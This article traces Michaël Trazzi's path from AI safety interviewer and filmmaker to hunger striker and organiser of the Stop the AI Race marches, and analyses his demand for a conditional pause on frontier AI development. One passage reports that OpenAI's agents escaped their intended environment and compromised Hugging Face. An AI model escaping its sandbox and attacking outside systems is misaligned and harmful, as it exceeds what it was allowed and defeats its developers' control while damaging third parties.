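# Michaël Trazzi's move from AI safety interviewer to protest organiser

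## How neutral Trazzi's interviews and films were before the protests

Michaël Trazzi is a French interviewer and filmmaker who covers the danger that advanced AI may pose to humanity. For several years he hosted The Inside View, a podcast of long conversations about that danger. In May 2025 he released a documentary about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the previous September. In September 2025 he went on hunger strike outside the London headquarters of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. The SF Standard (2025) reported that he set up there days after another activist, Guido Reichstadter, began a hunger strike outside the AI company Anthropic in San Francisco. In 2026 Trazzi organised Stop the AI Race, a campaign that marched on AI companies' offices in San Francisco.

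Whether Trazzi was a neutral journalist who became an activist depends on what "neutral" means, but a few other terms need explaining first.

Trazzi worries about artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* (2025), a Business Insider essay based on a conversation with him, he uses the term to mean AI that can do any economically valuable task a human can. He thought the leading models of 2025 were already getting close. He was more afraid of the next step, when AI automates AI research and builds its own successors without human oversight. The AI race is the competition among companies, and between the US and China, to be first to build the next frontier model, meaning one at or near the most capable level that exists at the time. In his strike statement, which appears in *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, Trazzi accused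 the companies of "racing to create ever more powerful AI systems".

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, writers, funders and campaigners trying to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI. It has an odd relationship with the companies building AI. The campaigner Holly Elmore explained why in *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an early 2024 episode of The Inside View. She said that for at least ten years, people in the community assumed politicians would think them crazy, so they tried to solve the problem technically and to influence whoever was building AI. Many took jobs at those companies. Elmore asked listeners to imagine climate activists and oil executives going to the same parties and dating each other.

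Trazzi came from this community. He studied computer science and AI in Paris because he wanted to work on AI safety, then did safety research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a now-closed centre that studied large-scale risks to humanity. He then moved into media with a podcast, *The Inside View*. An "inside view" is a prediction based on the details of a problem rather than the track record of similar cases, and Trazzi wanted the podcast to be a place for people's inside views about existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or something about as bad. Its guests up to April 2024 ranged from Ethan Perez, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, to Emil Wallner, a start-up founder who discussed AI optimism among other topics. Trazzi next made the film and then, in the summer of 2025, a channel of short clips.

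Whether Trazzi was neutral about AI risk depends on what neutral means. It can mean having no opinion on the subject, or having one but still giving people who disagree a fair hearing, or having one but staying out of campaigns.

Trazzi always had an opinion about AI risk. He chose his degree in order to work on AI safety, which suggests he already thought AI could be dangerous. In an old forum comment, collected in *All of Michaël Trazzi's Comments + Replies*, he tried to estimate what existential risk researchers had achieved, and wrote that he would be at least twice as worried about AI if they and all their work vanished. By early 2024, speaking of what ought to happen, he was telling Elmore that "we should probably stop everything". The useful tests of his neutrality are therefore whether he gave differing views a fair hearing and whether he used his interviews and films to campaign.

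### Two sceptics and a campaigner

In 2022 Trazzi interviewed Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University who doesn't worry much about existential risk. Richards argued that no AI can be good at literally everything, citing the no free lunch theorem, on which no learning algorithm can outperform all others across all possible tasks. He admitted that this doesn't settle much, because "all possible tasks" includes bizarre ones that nobody needs done. For the tasks people care about, he had an intuition but no proof that different systems would be good at different things. That also made him doubt the runaway scenario, since an AI that excels at writing code would produce another AI that excels at writing code, and he saw no reason for it to get better at manipulating people along the way. He said he'd take existential risk more seriously if larger models, with the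 same design and the same kind of training data, stopped showing silly behaviour however hard people probed.

Trazzi mostly asked Richards short questions and let him talk, but what he did afterwards is better evidence of how fair he was. He published a selection of quotes, and a reader on the forum LessWrong called Richards's point about AGI "disappointingly stupid". Another reader pointed out that Trazzi had left out Richards's concession that human-level generality is possible. Trazzi called the cut unfortunate, posted the whole exchange, and wrote out the best version of Richards's argument he could think of, while saying he didn't find it convincing.

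Trazzi gave these guests a fair hearing, but he was open about wanting to find the points that would convince sceptics that existential risk is worth thinking about. When a commenter suggested that the sceptics might turn out to be right, Trazzi replied that talking to them had shown him where arguments about AI risk "might be wrong or simply overconfident", but that he hadn't meant to suggest the sceptics were right. In a note accompanying his interview with the philosopher Raphaël Millière, another sceptic, he said that the two disagreed on most topics and that he wanted readers to be able to put the sceptics' case in its strongest form. He also gave Joscha Bach a long episode of The Inside View, *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*, whose title makes Bach's outlook clear.

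The Elmore interview is in one respect a better test of Trazzi's neutrality, because she was on his side and he could have gone easy on her. She was running the US branch of PauseAI, a protest movement, and wanted an indefinite global pause on training AI more capable than what already existed. They talked live on Twitter, with listeners joining in.

Trazzi asked whether anyone had ever advanced safety research without also advancing what AI can do. He thought researchers began to make real progress only once large language models gave them something concrete to study, so a pause might stop safety work too. Elmore asked whether they had made the progress they needed, and he conceded, "No, no, we haven't". He then proposed a 50-year pause on anything larger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and asked how confident she was that it would be safe to start again afterwards. She wasn't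 confident, but she said theoretical work might succeed or a different design might prove safer, especially with funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project. If nothing worked after 50 years, she thought people might have to decide never to build the technology.

Trazzi also suggested that early advocacy wastes effort. Campaigning for a pause in 2019 or 2021 would have been much harder than after ChatGPT, so perhaps campaigners should wait again. Elmore thought this plan was hopeless and compared it to braking just before a cliff when nobody knows where the cliff is. Plenty of people in AI safety had told her privately to wait for a "warning shot", an accident bad enough to alarm the public, but she said that movements don't form by themselves after a shock and that somebody has to organise the network beforehand. Trazzi came to agree that "starting now is good", but still wanted the community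 to build credibility by making predictions that later come true.

Trazzi offered a rough model of why the head of an AI company would race at all. Suppose OpenAI is two years ahead of everyone else. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, can race to the threshold of superhuman AI and only then choose how long to spend on safety. As an invented example, one month of safety work might leave a 10% risk of disaster, and ten months a 5% risk. Choosing one month would still leave a 90% "chance of becoming God". Elmore didn't dispute the logic, but she complained that the companies had recruited the people who might have objected.

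Trazzi also put the other camp's case to Elmore. He compared AI developers facing regulation to young people in the pandemic, who gave up years to protect others from a risk that looked tiny to them. He passed on his engineer friends' questions about who would still be allowed to buy which chips. When Elmore described her next protest, against OpenAI's work with the Pentagon, he said it felt risky to accuse a company before knowing what it was doing. She asked whether they should wait until they knew for sure, given that OpenAI kept such things from them. Trazzi also let Yaroslav, a listener who works in machine learning, question her several times. At the end Yaroslav said he had expected a pro-safety event where nobody else could speak.

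Trazzi was tougher on Elmore than on Richards, at least on the points above, but nearly all of his objections were about whether a pause was feasible and when to ask for it. He told her he didn't think advocating for one was bad, but he hadn't seen much evidence that it was working. He also asked whether turning up outside OpenAI every day until it gave in would do more than an occasional crowd. Elmore said that "even just one person showing up", for long enough, could be good. He was already thinking about tactics, though there's no sign that the hunger strike came from this exchange.

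### The SB 1047 film

Trazzi went further in the funding proposal he posted for the film in October 2024, promising a "balanced view" of the bill's supporters and opponents, along with "impartial analysis". He had already recorded 23 interviews. Nine were with supporters, including Elmore and the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener. Ten were with opponents, including Dean Ball of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. The other four were with two journalists and two people whom Trazzi placed somewhere in the middle. The two sides were nearly equal in number, but interview time was less evenly divided. The supporters each sat for one to three hours, while six of the ten opponents got about fifteen minutes each.

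The proposal also included a test of balance. After watching, people on each side should understand the other side better, and Trazzi suggested polling his interviewees and aiming for an average of at least 7 out of 10. He instead polled 21 people at The Curve, an AI conference, who saw a 65-minute rough cut in November 2024. Trazzi reported that their understanding of the different positions rose by 1.4 points, and that their opinion of the bill only weakly predicted whether they would recommend the film. The weak link is decent evidence of fairness, since a one-sided film would have divided viewers according to their opinion of the bill. But the audience was small and unusually well informed, and it didn't see the version released to the public.

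Trazzi had planned to spend 6 weeks and $55,000 on the film but spent 27 weeks and $157,000, as he explained in *SB-1047 Documentary Post-mortem*, which he wrote for Manifund, the crowdfunding site where he'd raised most of the money. He had rushed the conference cut in software that the later team couldn't build on, and he couldn't afford that team until more donations arrived. About $119,000 came through the Manifund grant and $20,000 from the Future of Life Institute, the group behind a 2023 open letter that called for a pause on training the largest models. This doesn't show that the money influenced the film, but a viewer who had read the word "impartial" would want to know about the funding.

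The film released on 5 May 2025 ran for 30 minutes. In notes published a week later, Trazzi said he had left out some valid criticisms of the bill to focus on the story of its passage and veto. One was that California should regulate the applications people build with AI instead of the models themselves. The law professor Gabriel Weil made another from the opposite side, arguing that the bill was too weak. The notes were less balanced than Trazzi's choice of guests. Under conflicts of interest, he listed only opponents of the bill, and he traced several of their talking points to lobbying by one venture capital firm, though he also wrote that many of the start-up founders he met were genuinely worried about open-source software. He also mentioned that safety-minded employees at Anthropic had wanted the company to back the bill. He seems to have interviewed both camps in good faith and then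 told the story as someone who regretted the veto.

### The clips, and ten dollars for PauseAI

The documentary reached about 20,000 views on YouTube and 100,000 on X. A single TikTok clip could get more views than that in days. By August 2025, Trazzi was asking donors for about $2,000 a week to cut clips full time, in a proposal titled *Grow an AI Safety TikTok Channel to Reach Tens of Millions*. They gave $29,700. From 10 to 23 August, the clips drew 2.6 million views. Nearly half came from one video, in which Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted what AI would do within a year or two. A clip of the technology critic Tristan Harris calling the race to build ever more powerful AI "insane" got 109,000 views, and one of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it, got 68,000.

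A fair hearing for sceptics is hard to find in Trazzi's interviews and films from before the protests, and he wasn't attempting one. He told donors that he put clips wholly about AI safety first, then clips that touched on it, then clips that merely showed AI to be a big deal and might bring more people in. He hoped some of those viewers would end up joining the AI safety community. He also scored his videos on how well they spread a message, a measure that an even-handed journalist would have no use for. When two other people set out to compare video makers by cost-effectiveness, Trazzi rated his ten best-performing TikToks at 0.75 for how well the message matched what the raters wanted spread and 0.45 for how faithfully it came across. Multiplied by 3 for the quality of the audience, that gives about 1, a figure he later revised downwards.

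Trazzi's TikTok clips didn't include calls to action. His reason was that a call to action at the end makes people swipe away, and TikTok then shows the video to fewer people. He was considering a pinned video with a strong appeal instead, because he had seen an earlier one get many viewers to act.

Trazzi gave protest very little direct support. In 2024 he gave $10 to a fund for PauseAI volunteers, the same amount he gave to each of three much more conventional organisations in the community. Small gifts in that funding round worked partly as votes, because a matching fund favoured projects with many donors. Trazzi wrote that he was glad PauseAI existed and organised protests, and that he trusted Elmore with the project. He also complained that there had been few protests that year and that, as far as he could tell, none had brought 100 people to one place.

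Trazzi was neutral in the sense that he stayed out of campaigns until September 2025, though his neutrality had been weakening for a while. He had reminded listeners of the date of Elmore's next protest and had hoped to show his film to lawmakers. But other people had written the demands and stood outside the offices, while he interviewed or filmed them.

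## The September 2025 hunger strike and the reasons Trazzi gave

On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist, set up a folding chair and a chalkboard outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters and began a hunger strike, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*, he gave a security guard a letter asking to meet Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and planned to keep going until Amodei agreed. He had also fasted for two weeks in April 2022 to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency.

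Trazzi began his fast outside DeepMind's London headquarters on 5 September. Denys Sheremet flew in from Amsterdam to join him, saying in his opening statement that he would stay for one to three weeks. During the fast, Trazzi wrote that he was watching his health, that medics at nearby King's Cross were willing to help, and that he thought the strikes were "relatively safe" given their length so far. On 11 September, his seventh day, he announced that he had fainted and was stopping on the advice of two doctors. Sheremet fasted for 16 days and Reichstadter for 30. Some later reports describe Trazzi's fast as "multi-week", but only the other two men fasted that long.

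DeepMind responded in a statement to The Verge, a technology news site, although Morgan (2026), who wrote about Reichstadter for the magazine UnHerd, reported that neither company had responded. DeepMind said that people would have different views about a fast-moving technology, and that safety and responsible governance had always been among its top priorities. It didn't address Trazzi's demand that its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, promise a halt if the other major companies agreed to one.

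### The argument for striking

Trazzi's opening statement reused whole sentences from Reichstadter's, which appears in *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*. Both men wrote that "we are in an emergency". But Trazzi was striking over a harm that hadn't happened yet. He dropped Reichstadter's claim that AI is already doing serious harm to society, and in one sentence he changed "catastrophic harm" to "human extinction".

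Trazzi explained his reasons in *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London*, on the fourth day of his strike. He feared AI that automates its own research and gets far out of control, and he thought it more likely than not that AI would reach that stage before 2030. He didn't believe that the models of 2025 could cause a catastrophe directly. He also complained that people's actions didn't match the gravity of what they were talking about, since people who accept the danger carry on racing to build AI. He said that the strike was about "aligning actions with beliefs", meaning that people ought to act in proportion to what they believe.

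Declaring an emergency while conceding that today's models can't cause a catastrophe makes sense if nobody could stop the dangerous kind of AI once it existed, because then the only time to act is beforehand. The concession has held up fairly well. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development. AI systems acting outside their developer's control had done serious harm, but it was well short of a catastrophe.

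The claim about escape is harder to test. Trazzi's example was an AI vastly better than any human at engineering viruses. In 2022, Blake Richards doubted that an AI that got better at writing code would get better at anything else. That doubt looks weaker now. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, made major gains in science, coding, cybersecurity and professional work at once, so an AI that designed a better general-purpose model might well improve many abilities together.

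Still, an AI can be very capable without being out of control. The best evidence for Trazzi's worry about control comes from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. He wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. (Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend.) His admission shows that the safeguards are inadequate, but it doesn't show that an AI would escape them.

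### Whether AI will automate its own research before 2030

Trazzi's forecast is slightly ambiguous because "that stage" could mean either AI that automates AI research or the superhuman virus engineer he described just before. The first reading is easier to check.

After the strike, Trazzi estimated in a forum comment when AI would be able to complete month-long tasks. An AI's "time horizon" is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it can complete with a given reliability. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% reliability. If the horizon doubles every five months, five doublings bring it to about 154 hours, or roughly a month of work, which Trazzi put at January 2028. At 80% reliability the starting horizon is shorter, so he counted about eight doublings and got April 2029. Both dates fall before 2030, but they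 depend on the trend continuing, and completing a month-long software task isn't the same as running a research programme.

He also put five sets of questions to the makers of a newer forecasting model, all pointing towards faster progress. He asked, for instance, why the diminishing returns of past research should still apply once AI helps with the research, and whether companies were as short of computing power for experiments as the model assumed. These questions are fair, but someone checking a forecast would also look for reasons why progress might be slower. Trazzi had heard at least one from an Anthropic employee, who told him, roughly, that having AI write 90% of the code wasn't so remarkable because most of the work is in the other 10%.

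Evidence from 2026 somewhat supports Trazzi's view but doesn't settle the matter. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter about automated AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi took it as a clear sign that many people at the major labs expect automated AI research to speed up soon. GPT-6 Astra's gains in coding and science also support Trazzi's view. The employees who signed the letter see the work up close, but they could expect automated research to speed up without expecting AI to take over the research before 2030.

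### People who accept the danger and race anyway

There is little doubt that people building frontier models recognise the danger. Hassabis and Amodei had both signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In the July letter, the employees wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Zvi strongly endorsed their request.

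Trazzi treated this as a mismatch between belief and action, but the letter suggests another explanation. A company may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still think that slowing down alone would only let a competitor take the lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the same situation across the American labs. Trazzi seems to have understood this, since he asked DeepMind for a promise that depended on the other labs. The premise is true, but it doesn't show that the people racing are hypocrites.

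### Drastic or effective

The last step is the weakest, at least as a reason for a hunger strike. Someone who thinks AI will probably get out of control within five years should be willing to give up a great deal to prevent it, but it doesn't follow that giving up a great deal will help. If a house is on fire, the best way to get people out might just be a phone call. A fast can show how strongly a person believes something, but we need a further argument to conclude that it's the right response.

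Mikhail Samin, a critic of the strikes, wrote that the strikers felt powerless and were "vibe-protesting". Trazzi replied that he agreed people should act on a real theory of change, meaning an account of how an action is supposed to achieve its goal. He said he had thought a lot about whether the strike would do more good than harm, and believed it was working.

There's some evidence that he had. Hours before he began, he wrote a comment defending Reichstadter's choice of Anthropic over a more reckless company. He argued that many of Anthropic's employees cared about safety, so a hunger strike at the entrance would cause more argument inside the company. He added that Amodei had spoken publicly about AI risk and would look inconsistent if he acted against the striker. Trazzi also thought Reichstadter had a much better chance of meeting the leadership there than at OpenAI. He predicted that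 the strike would probably lead to others outside other labs, and he then started one himself.

Reichstadter described his reasons differently. In the interview *Day 16 Hunger Strike*, he said that he couldn't live with himself if he let society sleepwalk into disaster, which is a reason to act even if the act fails. The two men's reasons overlap, since Reichstadter also believes that civil resistance works, and Trazzi's line about aligning actions with beliefs sounds more like duty than strategy. But when a critic pressed Trazzi, he defended the strike in terms of its effects.

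The mismatch Trazzi complained about hasn't gone away. On 2 December 2026, *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reported that Elliot Callender, aged 22, was on the tenth day of a new hunger strike outside Anthropic. It also described a gap between AI safety advocates' urgency and their openness to drastic measures. Trazzi might see that gap as a failure to act on a belief, but it could equally mean that many advocates hold the belief and have decided that drastic measures wouldn't help.

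### An ally and a chance to be honest

Trazzi also had reasons that didn't depend on any forecast. He wrote that he joined partly to support Reichstadter, which felt like "helping an ally, joining forces", and that he probably wouldn't have been outside DeepMind without Reichstadter's example. This helps to explain the timing. By September 2025 he had worried about AI for years, and nothing in his argument required him to start that particular week, but Reichstadter was already on hunger strike.

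He also said he found it empowering to be completely honest about what he thought DeepMind should do. People on the street supported him, including employees of Google, DeepMind, Meta and Sony. Outside DeepMind he could say what he wanted the company to do, whereas an interviewer has to leave room for the guest's opinion and a filmmaker who promises balance has to leave room for everybody's. He didn't make that comparison himself, but it fits the relief he described.

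### The frustration explanation

The usual explanation is that Trazzi turned to protest because he was frustrated with slow policymaking and with the strategy of making AI safer from inside the companies.

There is decent evidence that Trazzi disagreed with the strategy of working on safety from inside AI companies. He told The Verge about a DeepMind employee who thought extinction from AI was more likely than not, but preferred to work for a company that took safety seriously. This is Trazzi's account of one unnamed person, so it isn't evidence of how common the view is at DeepMind. The reasoning is easy to follow. If somebody is going to build the technology anyway, it's better for careful people to be involved. Whether that justifies taking the job depends on whether the employee's safety work reduces the danger more than it adds to it by helping the company race.

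In a later forum discussion of this disagreement, Trazzi wrote that some people think alignment research is worth doing even though it might provide cover for racing, while others think the cover is too big a problem and would rather work on stopping the race. He also suggested that people who think stopping the race is nearly impossible try to make superintelligence safe, while people who think making it safe under race conditions is nearly impossible try to stop the race. His protests put him in the second group. But he also wrote that most of the people he met who identified as members of the AI safety community seemed sincere, and during the strike he denied having portrayed anyone as awful or feeling powerless. "Frustration" may be too strong a word for his view that the insiders had made the wrong bet.

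There is less evidence that events in AI policy led Trazzi to strike. He had made a film about the veto of SB 1047, but he didn't say that the veto had made him give up on legislation. He mentioned neither the bill nor the veto in *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, and his Business Insider essay refers only to a documentary on American AI policy. He did discuss the bill in a comment he wrote hours before starting the strike. He believed that the two main pressures on Anthropic over SB 1047 had been Amazon, a major investor, and the company's own safety-conscious staff, which gave him a reason to think a protest could influence a company through its employees.

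So the link between the veto and the hunger strike is an inference. It's plausible, because he had watched a bill he cared about pass the legislature and then fail. But almost a year separated the veto from the strike, and he spent much of that year finishing the film and making clips. The film's use in policy work also continued after the strike. *One year of PauseAI UK* records a screening in the UK Parliament in October 2025, intended to inform members about AI legislation.

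Impatience with policy would still have been reasonable. In September 2026 the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter from the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety. These lawmakers had succeeded where SB 1047 failed, yet they thought coordinated efforts to pace AI development were "likely the only mechanisms" capable of preventing a catastrophe, and they called on the companies to work together.

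Trazzi's own complaints along these lines came after the hunger strike. In *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, Trazzi (2026) announced a protest march for March 2026 and noted that Anthropic had removed the commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models grow more capable. In September 2026 he complained that the US government hadn't answered calls from Amodei and Sam Altman to help pace AI development, and announced a march to ask San Francisco's local authorities to step in instead.

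## The conditional pause Trazzi asked companies to promise

A conditional pause is a promise by one company to stop developing new frontier models if every other major developer does the same. In *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, Trazzi asked Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would halt on those terms. The promise doesn't require a company to change anything until the others agree.

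In *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London*, Trazzi said his demand was about coordination and ruled out a unilateral pause, in which one company stops whatever the others do. In *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter raised the usual objection to a unilateral pause, calling it an irreversible move with very little chance of spreading to the rest of the world. Another replied that staying in the race only makes sense if Anthropic would solve alignment in time and whichever company overtook it wouldn't, which the commenter found highly implausible.

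Other campaigners want much more than a promise. Stop AI, a civil disobedience group separate from Trazzi's similarly named campaign, wants a permanent and binding international ban on developing AGI, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). PauseAI's *Theory of Change* calls for a global halt until people know how to build frontier AI safely and under democratic control.

A pause can also depend on what a model does in tests. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that all frontier developers stop certain work whenever one of them finds sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model, and analyse those capabilities before resuming. Trazzi's pause doesn't need an alarming test result to begin, but he didn't say what would end it, whereas PauseAI and *Coordinated Pausing* both give at least a rough answer.

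### How the wording changed

Trazzi's wording varied even during the strike. In his Business Insider essay, he wanted Hassabis to commit not to release another frontier model if the other leading companies agreed to the same. Referring to release rather than development may just be loose phrasing in an edited conversation, but the difference is important because a company that stopped releasing models could still train them in private and use them to automate its own research, which is what Trazzi fears most. His demands in 2026 were all about development.

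For the March 2026 protest, Trazzi chose Amodei at Anthropic, Altman at OpenAI and Elon Musk at xAI as new targets. He wanted them to state whether their companies would halt work on new frontier models if every other major lab "credibly does the same". On its event page, Stop The AI Race (2026) said that every chief executive "must publicly commit" to this conditional pause, but further down it asked them only to say whether they would pause if the others did, which an executive could do by answering "no".

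Hassabis wasn't on the March list. Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten explained in *Open Thread 424* (2026) that Hassabis had already informally agreed to something like this in principle. The organisers seem to have decided later that this wasn't enough. When Stop The AI Race (2026) called a second march, originally for 27 June, it put Hassabis back on the list and left Musk off.

By July, Trazzi wanted the chief executives to promise to halt work on more powerful models if every other major AI company "(and China)" did the same. He may have meant only Chinese companies, which the March wording already covered. If he meant the country, the condition now required a decision by the Chinese government, so an agreement among companies alone could not satisfy it.

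The demand still appealed to people who dislike vague protests. Sloan (2026) wrote in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that he wouldn't have joined a march about AI being bad in general, but that this one had an actual objective that could conceivably be met. The promise is clearly achievable, since a chief executive could make it in one sentence. Whether it would lead to a pause is harder to say and depends on what the companies want.

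### What a promise can do

Suppose there are only two companies, A and B, and each can pause or race. The numbers below are invented. A higher number means a better outcome from the company's own point of view.

| What the companies do | If each prefers a joint pause to racing alone | If each prefers racing alone to a joint pause |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 4 each | 4 each |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 each |
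| One races while the other pauses | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other | 5 for the racer, 0 for the other |

Game theorists call the situation in the middle column a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Company A would like to pause, but only if B does too. If A thinks B will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 4*p* to A on average, while racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. So A should pause only if *p* is above two thirds. Two companies that both want to pause might therefore keep racing if each thinks the other is only 50% likely to pause.

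A public promise could fix this. If B believes that A will match whatever it does, B can choose between a joint pause worth 4 and a joint race worth 2. But if both companies promise to pause when the other does, they can both keep their promises while racing forever, so someone still has to set a date for the pause.

The right-hand column is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is now better for A whatever B does, since 5 beats 4 and 2 beats 0, even though both would be better off if both paused. The promise can still work if each company can see what the other is doing and respond immediately. But either company would do even better by announcing a pause and training in secret.

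That's why a prisoner's dilemma needs verification. Suppose inspectors have a probability *q* of catching B's secret training before it succeeds, and A resumes racing if they catch it. Cheating is then worth 2*q* + 5(1 − *q*), or 5 − 3*q*, which is worse than an honest pause only if *q* is above one third. A bigger payoff from racing alone makes a promise without inspections less reliable. If that payoff were 15 instead of 5, inspectors would need to catch about 85% of cheats.

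It isn't obvious which column describes the real companies. Axios called their situation a prisoner's dilemma. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* did too, on the grounds that each chief executive would prefer to slow down but won't do it alone. But that's also true in a stag hunt. To call the situation a prisoner's dilemma, we'd have to know that a company would keep racing even after all the others had stopped.

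In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) questioned whether coordination is as hard as people assume, since some of those apparently trapped in the race say that AI is a huge and imminent risk. If they mean it, racing alone shouldn't look very attractive to them. But Trazzi had once suggested to Elmore that the head of a leading company might see a 90% "chance of becoming God", which would make the race a prisoner's dilemma with a very large prize.

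### Asking companies or asking governments

Mikhail Samin, who also criticised the hunger strikes as "vibe-protesting", thought Trazzi was asking for the wrong thing. He considered it "vanishingly unlikely" that all the other major companies would agree to halt unless the US government told them to. If the condition will never be met, DeepMind's promise can't lead to a halt and is useful only for making the company's position public. Samin suggested that Trazzi ask the companies to lobby the government to stop everyone, perhaps on condition that China did the same.

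Another commenter, who was also sceptical of hunger strikes, replied that this was the point and called the demand "a very smart move". The commenter argued that DeepMind could easily accept it because the other companies wouldn't agree to it, and that its acceptance would be a major publicity win for people who want a pause. Trazzi thought that the demand was reasonable given what Hassabis had said about AI safety, and that DeepMind might well give in to it. Scott Alexander also considered the request reasonable, but so unlikely to succeed that protests about it would probably do more to raise awareness.

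Samin seems right that a promise wouldn't be enough, especially if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, because they can't easily inspect each other and have no power to punish one that cheats. But a company that has publicly promised to stop if everyone else does would find it awkward to oppose a law making everyone stop. The weakness of the publicity argument is that a promise nobody expects to have to keep reveals little about what a company would do if the others did stop.

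### China and secret training

A government could force companies in its own country to stop, but not those in other countries. Jungpil Hahn, a professor in Singapore, argued in *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions* that AI is now so central to the rivalry between the US and China that complying with a joint pause would be "strategically irrational for either party". Hahn also thought the usual comparison with nuclear weapons counted against a pause, because arms control succeeded by managing the deployment of weapons through inspections and treaties, without requiring a pause in physics research.

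Cheating may also be more tempting with AI than with weapons. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* contains a conversation between a supporter of a pause and antra, a contributor to Anima Labs. Antra argued that a country has to reveal a weapon of mass destruction to get much use out of it, but can benefit from an AI it keeps secret. There is also a lot of untracked computing power. Antra doubted that regulators could stop the training of new AIs for more than three or four years before somebody cheated. The supporter still thought a treaty was possible if governments worked it out in advance, but came away more wary of a pause.

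Some supporters of a mutual pause reply that China has a reason to agree now, while it's behind in computing power. Critics answer that China could use the pause to catch up on chips, unless the agreement also covered chip production. Supporters say that if both governments signed and then cheated, their secret projects would still be slower than today's open commercial race. Critics worry that governments would then build the most dangerous models where no outside safety researcher could study them.

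These are good reasons to doubt that a pause would last, but weaker reasons to refuse Trazzi's promise. If China doesn't stop, the condition isn't met and the company doesn't have to stop either. The main problem is secret training, because a company could think the condition had been met when it hadn't. The word "credibly" in the March demand was presumably meant to deal with this, but Trazzi didn't say who would check.

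### What the companies said

Hassabis had refused to sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. He objected that only the signatories would stop, when a pause would need the whole world, including China, to take part and somebody to monitor it. He also worried that chips would keep improving during a long pause, so that afterwards a lone programmer at home might have the computing power of a data centre. A conditional pause addresses his objection that only the signatories would stop, but not his concerns about monitoring and chips.

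At Davos in January 2026, the journalist Emily Chang put almost exactly Trazzi's condition to Hassabis. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) records her asking whether he would advocate for a pause if every other big AI company in the world were willing to join one. "I think so," Hassabis said, before describing his old dream of companies collaborating scientifically as AGI got close. This is the nearest any of the chief executives came to Trazzi's demand that month. But Hassabis said only that he would probably advocate for a pause, and didn't promise that DeepMind would stop.

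Amodei attached a further condition. In the transcript published by the World Economic Forum, he said he couldn't just slow down because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace, and it was very hard to make an enforceable agreement with them. If the US stopped selling chips to China, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that they could work that out. Stop The AI Race told marchers that Amodei would "figure something out" if only the two of them were in the race. That summary is fair but leaves out the chips. Amodei wanted to restrict China's ability to compete, whereas Trazzi wanted China to stop as well.

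The campaign also pointed to OpenAI's charter, which it described as committing the company to stop competing if another lab is closer to AGI. That differs from a conditional pause because, if OpenAI kept its promise, the leading lab could still build AGI, with one fewer competitor.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause the development of more powerful models if suitable safeguards weren't ready, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. That commitment applied whatever Anthropic's rivals did, so it was stricter than anything Trazzi was asking for. According to the headline, the reason for dropping it was that pausing is pointless while everybody else is "blazing ahead". If that was the problem, a conditional pause should have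 been easier to accept, because Anthropic would only have had to stop when the others did. But Alexander noted that the new policy didn't explicitly commit to that either.

Anthropic went further in June. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI. They wrote that if systems existed to verify that developers had stopped, "we expect that we would" slow down or pause, provided others at or near the frontier verifiably did too. They admitted that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever secretly continued could inherit the lead. They added that a pause would need rules on what starts it, what ends it and who decides. Hahn complained that they had raised these questions without answering them.

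Trazzi answered that expecting to do something isn't committing to do it. A company that fails to do what it expected has only made a bad prediction about itself, whereas breaking a promise is wrong. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* was harsher, and warned campaigners not to count deliberately vague statements as wins. Sloan was more generous, and thought the statement plainly kept the spirit of the marchers' demand despite adding a few clauses. Those clauses, about verification, are the most defensible part of Anthropic's statement, because without them the company might stop while a rival trained in secret. If Anthropic replaced "expect" with "commit", it would more or less meet Trazzi's demand, although it still wouldn't have to do anything until the verification systems existed.

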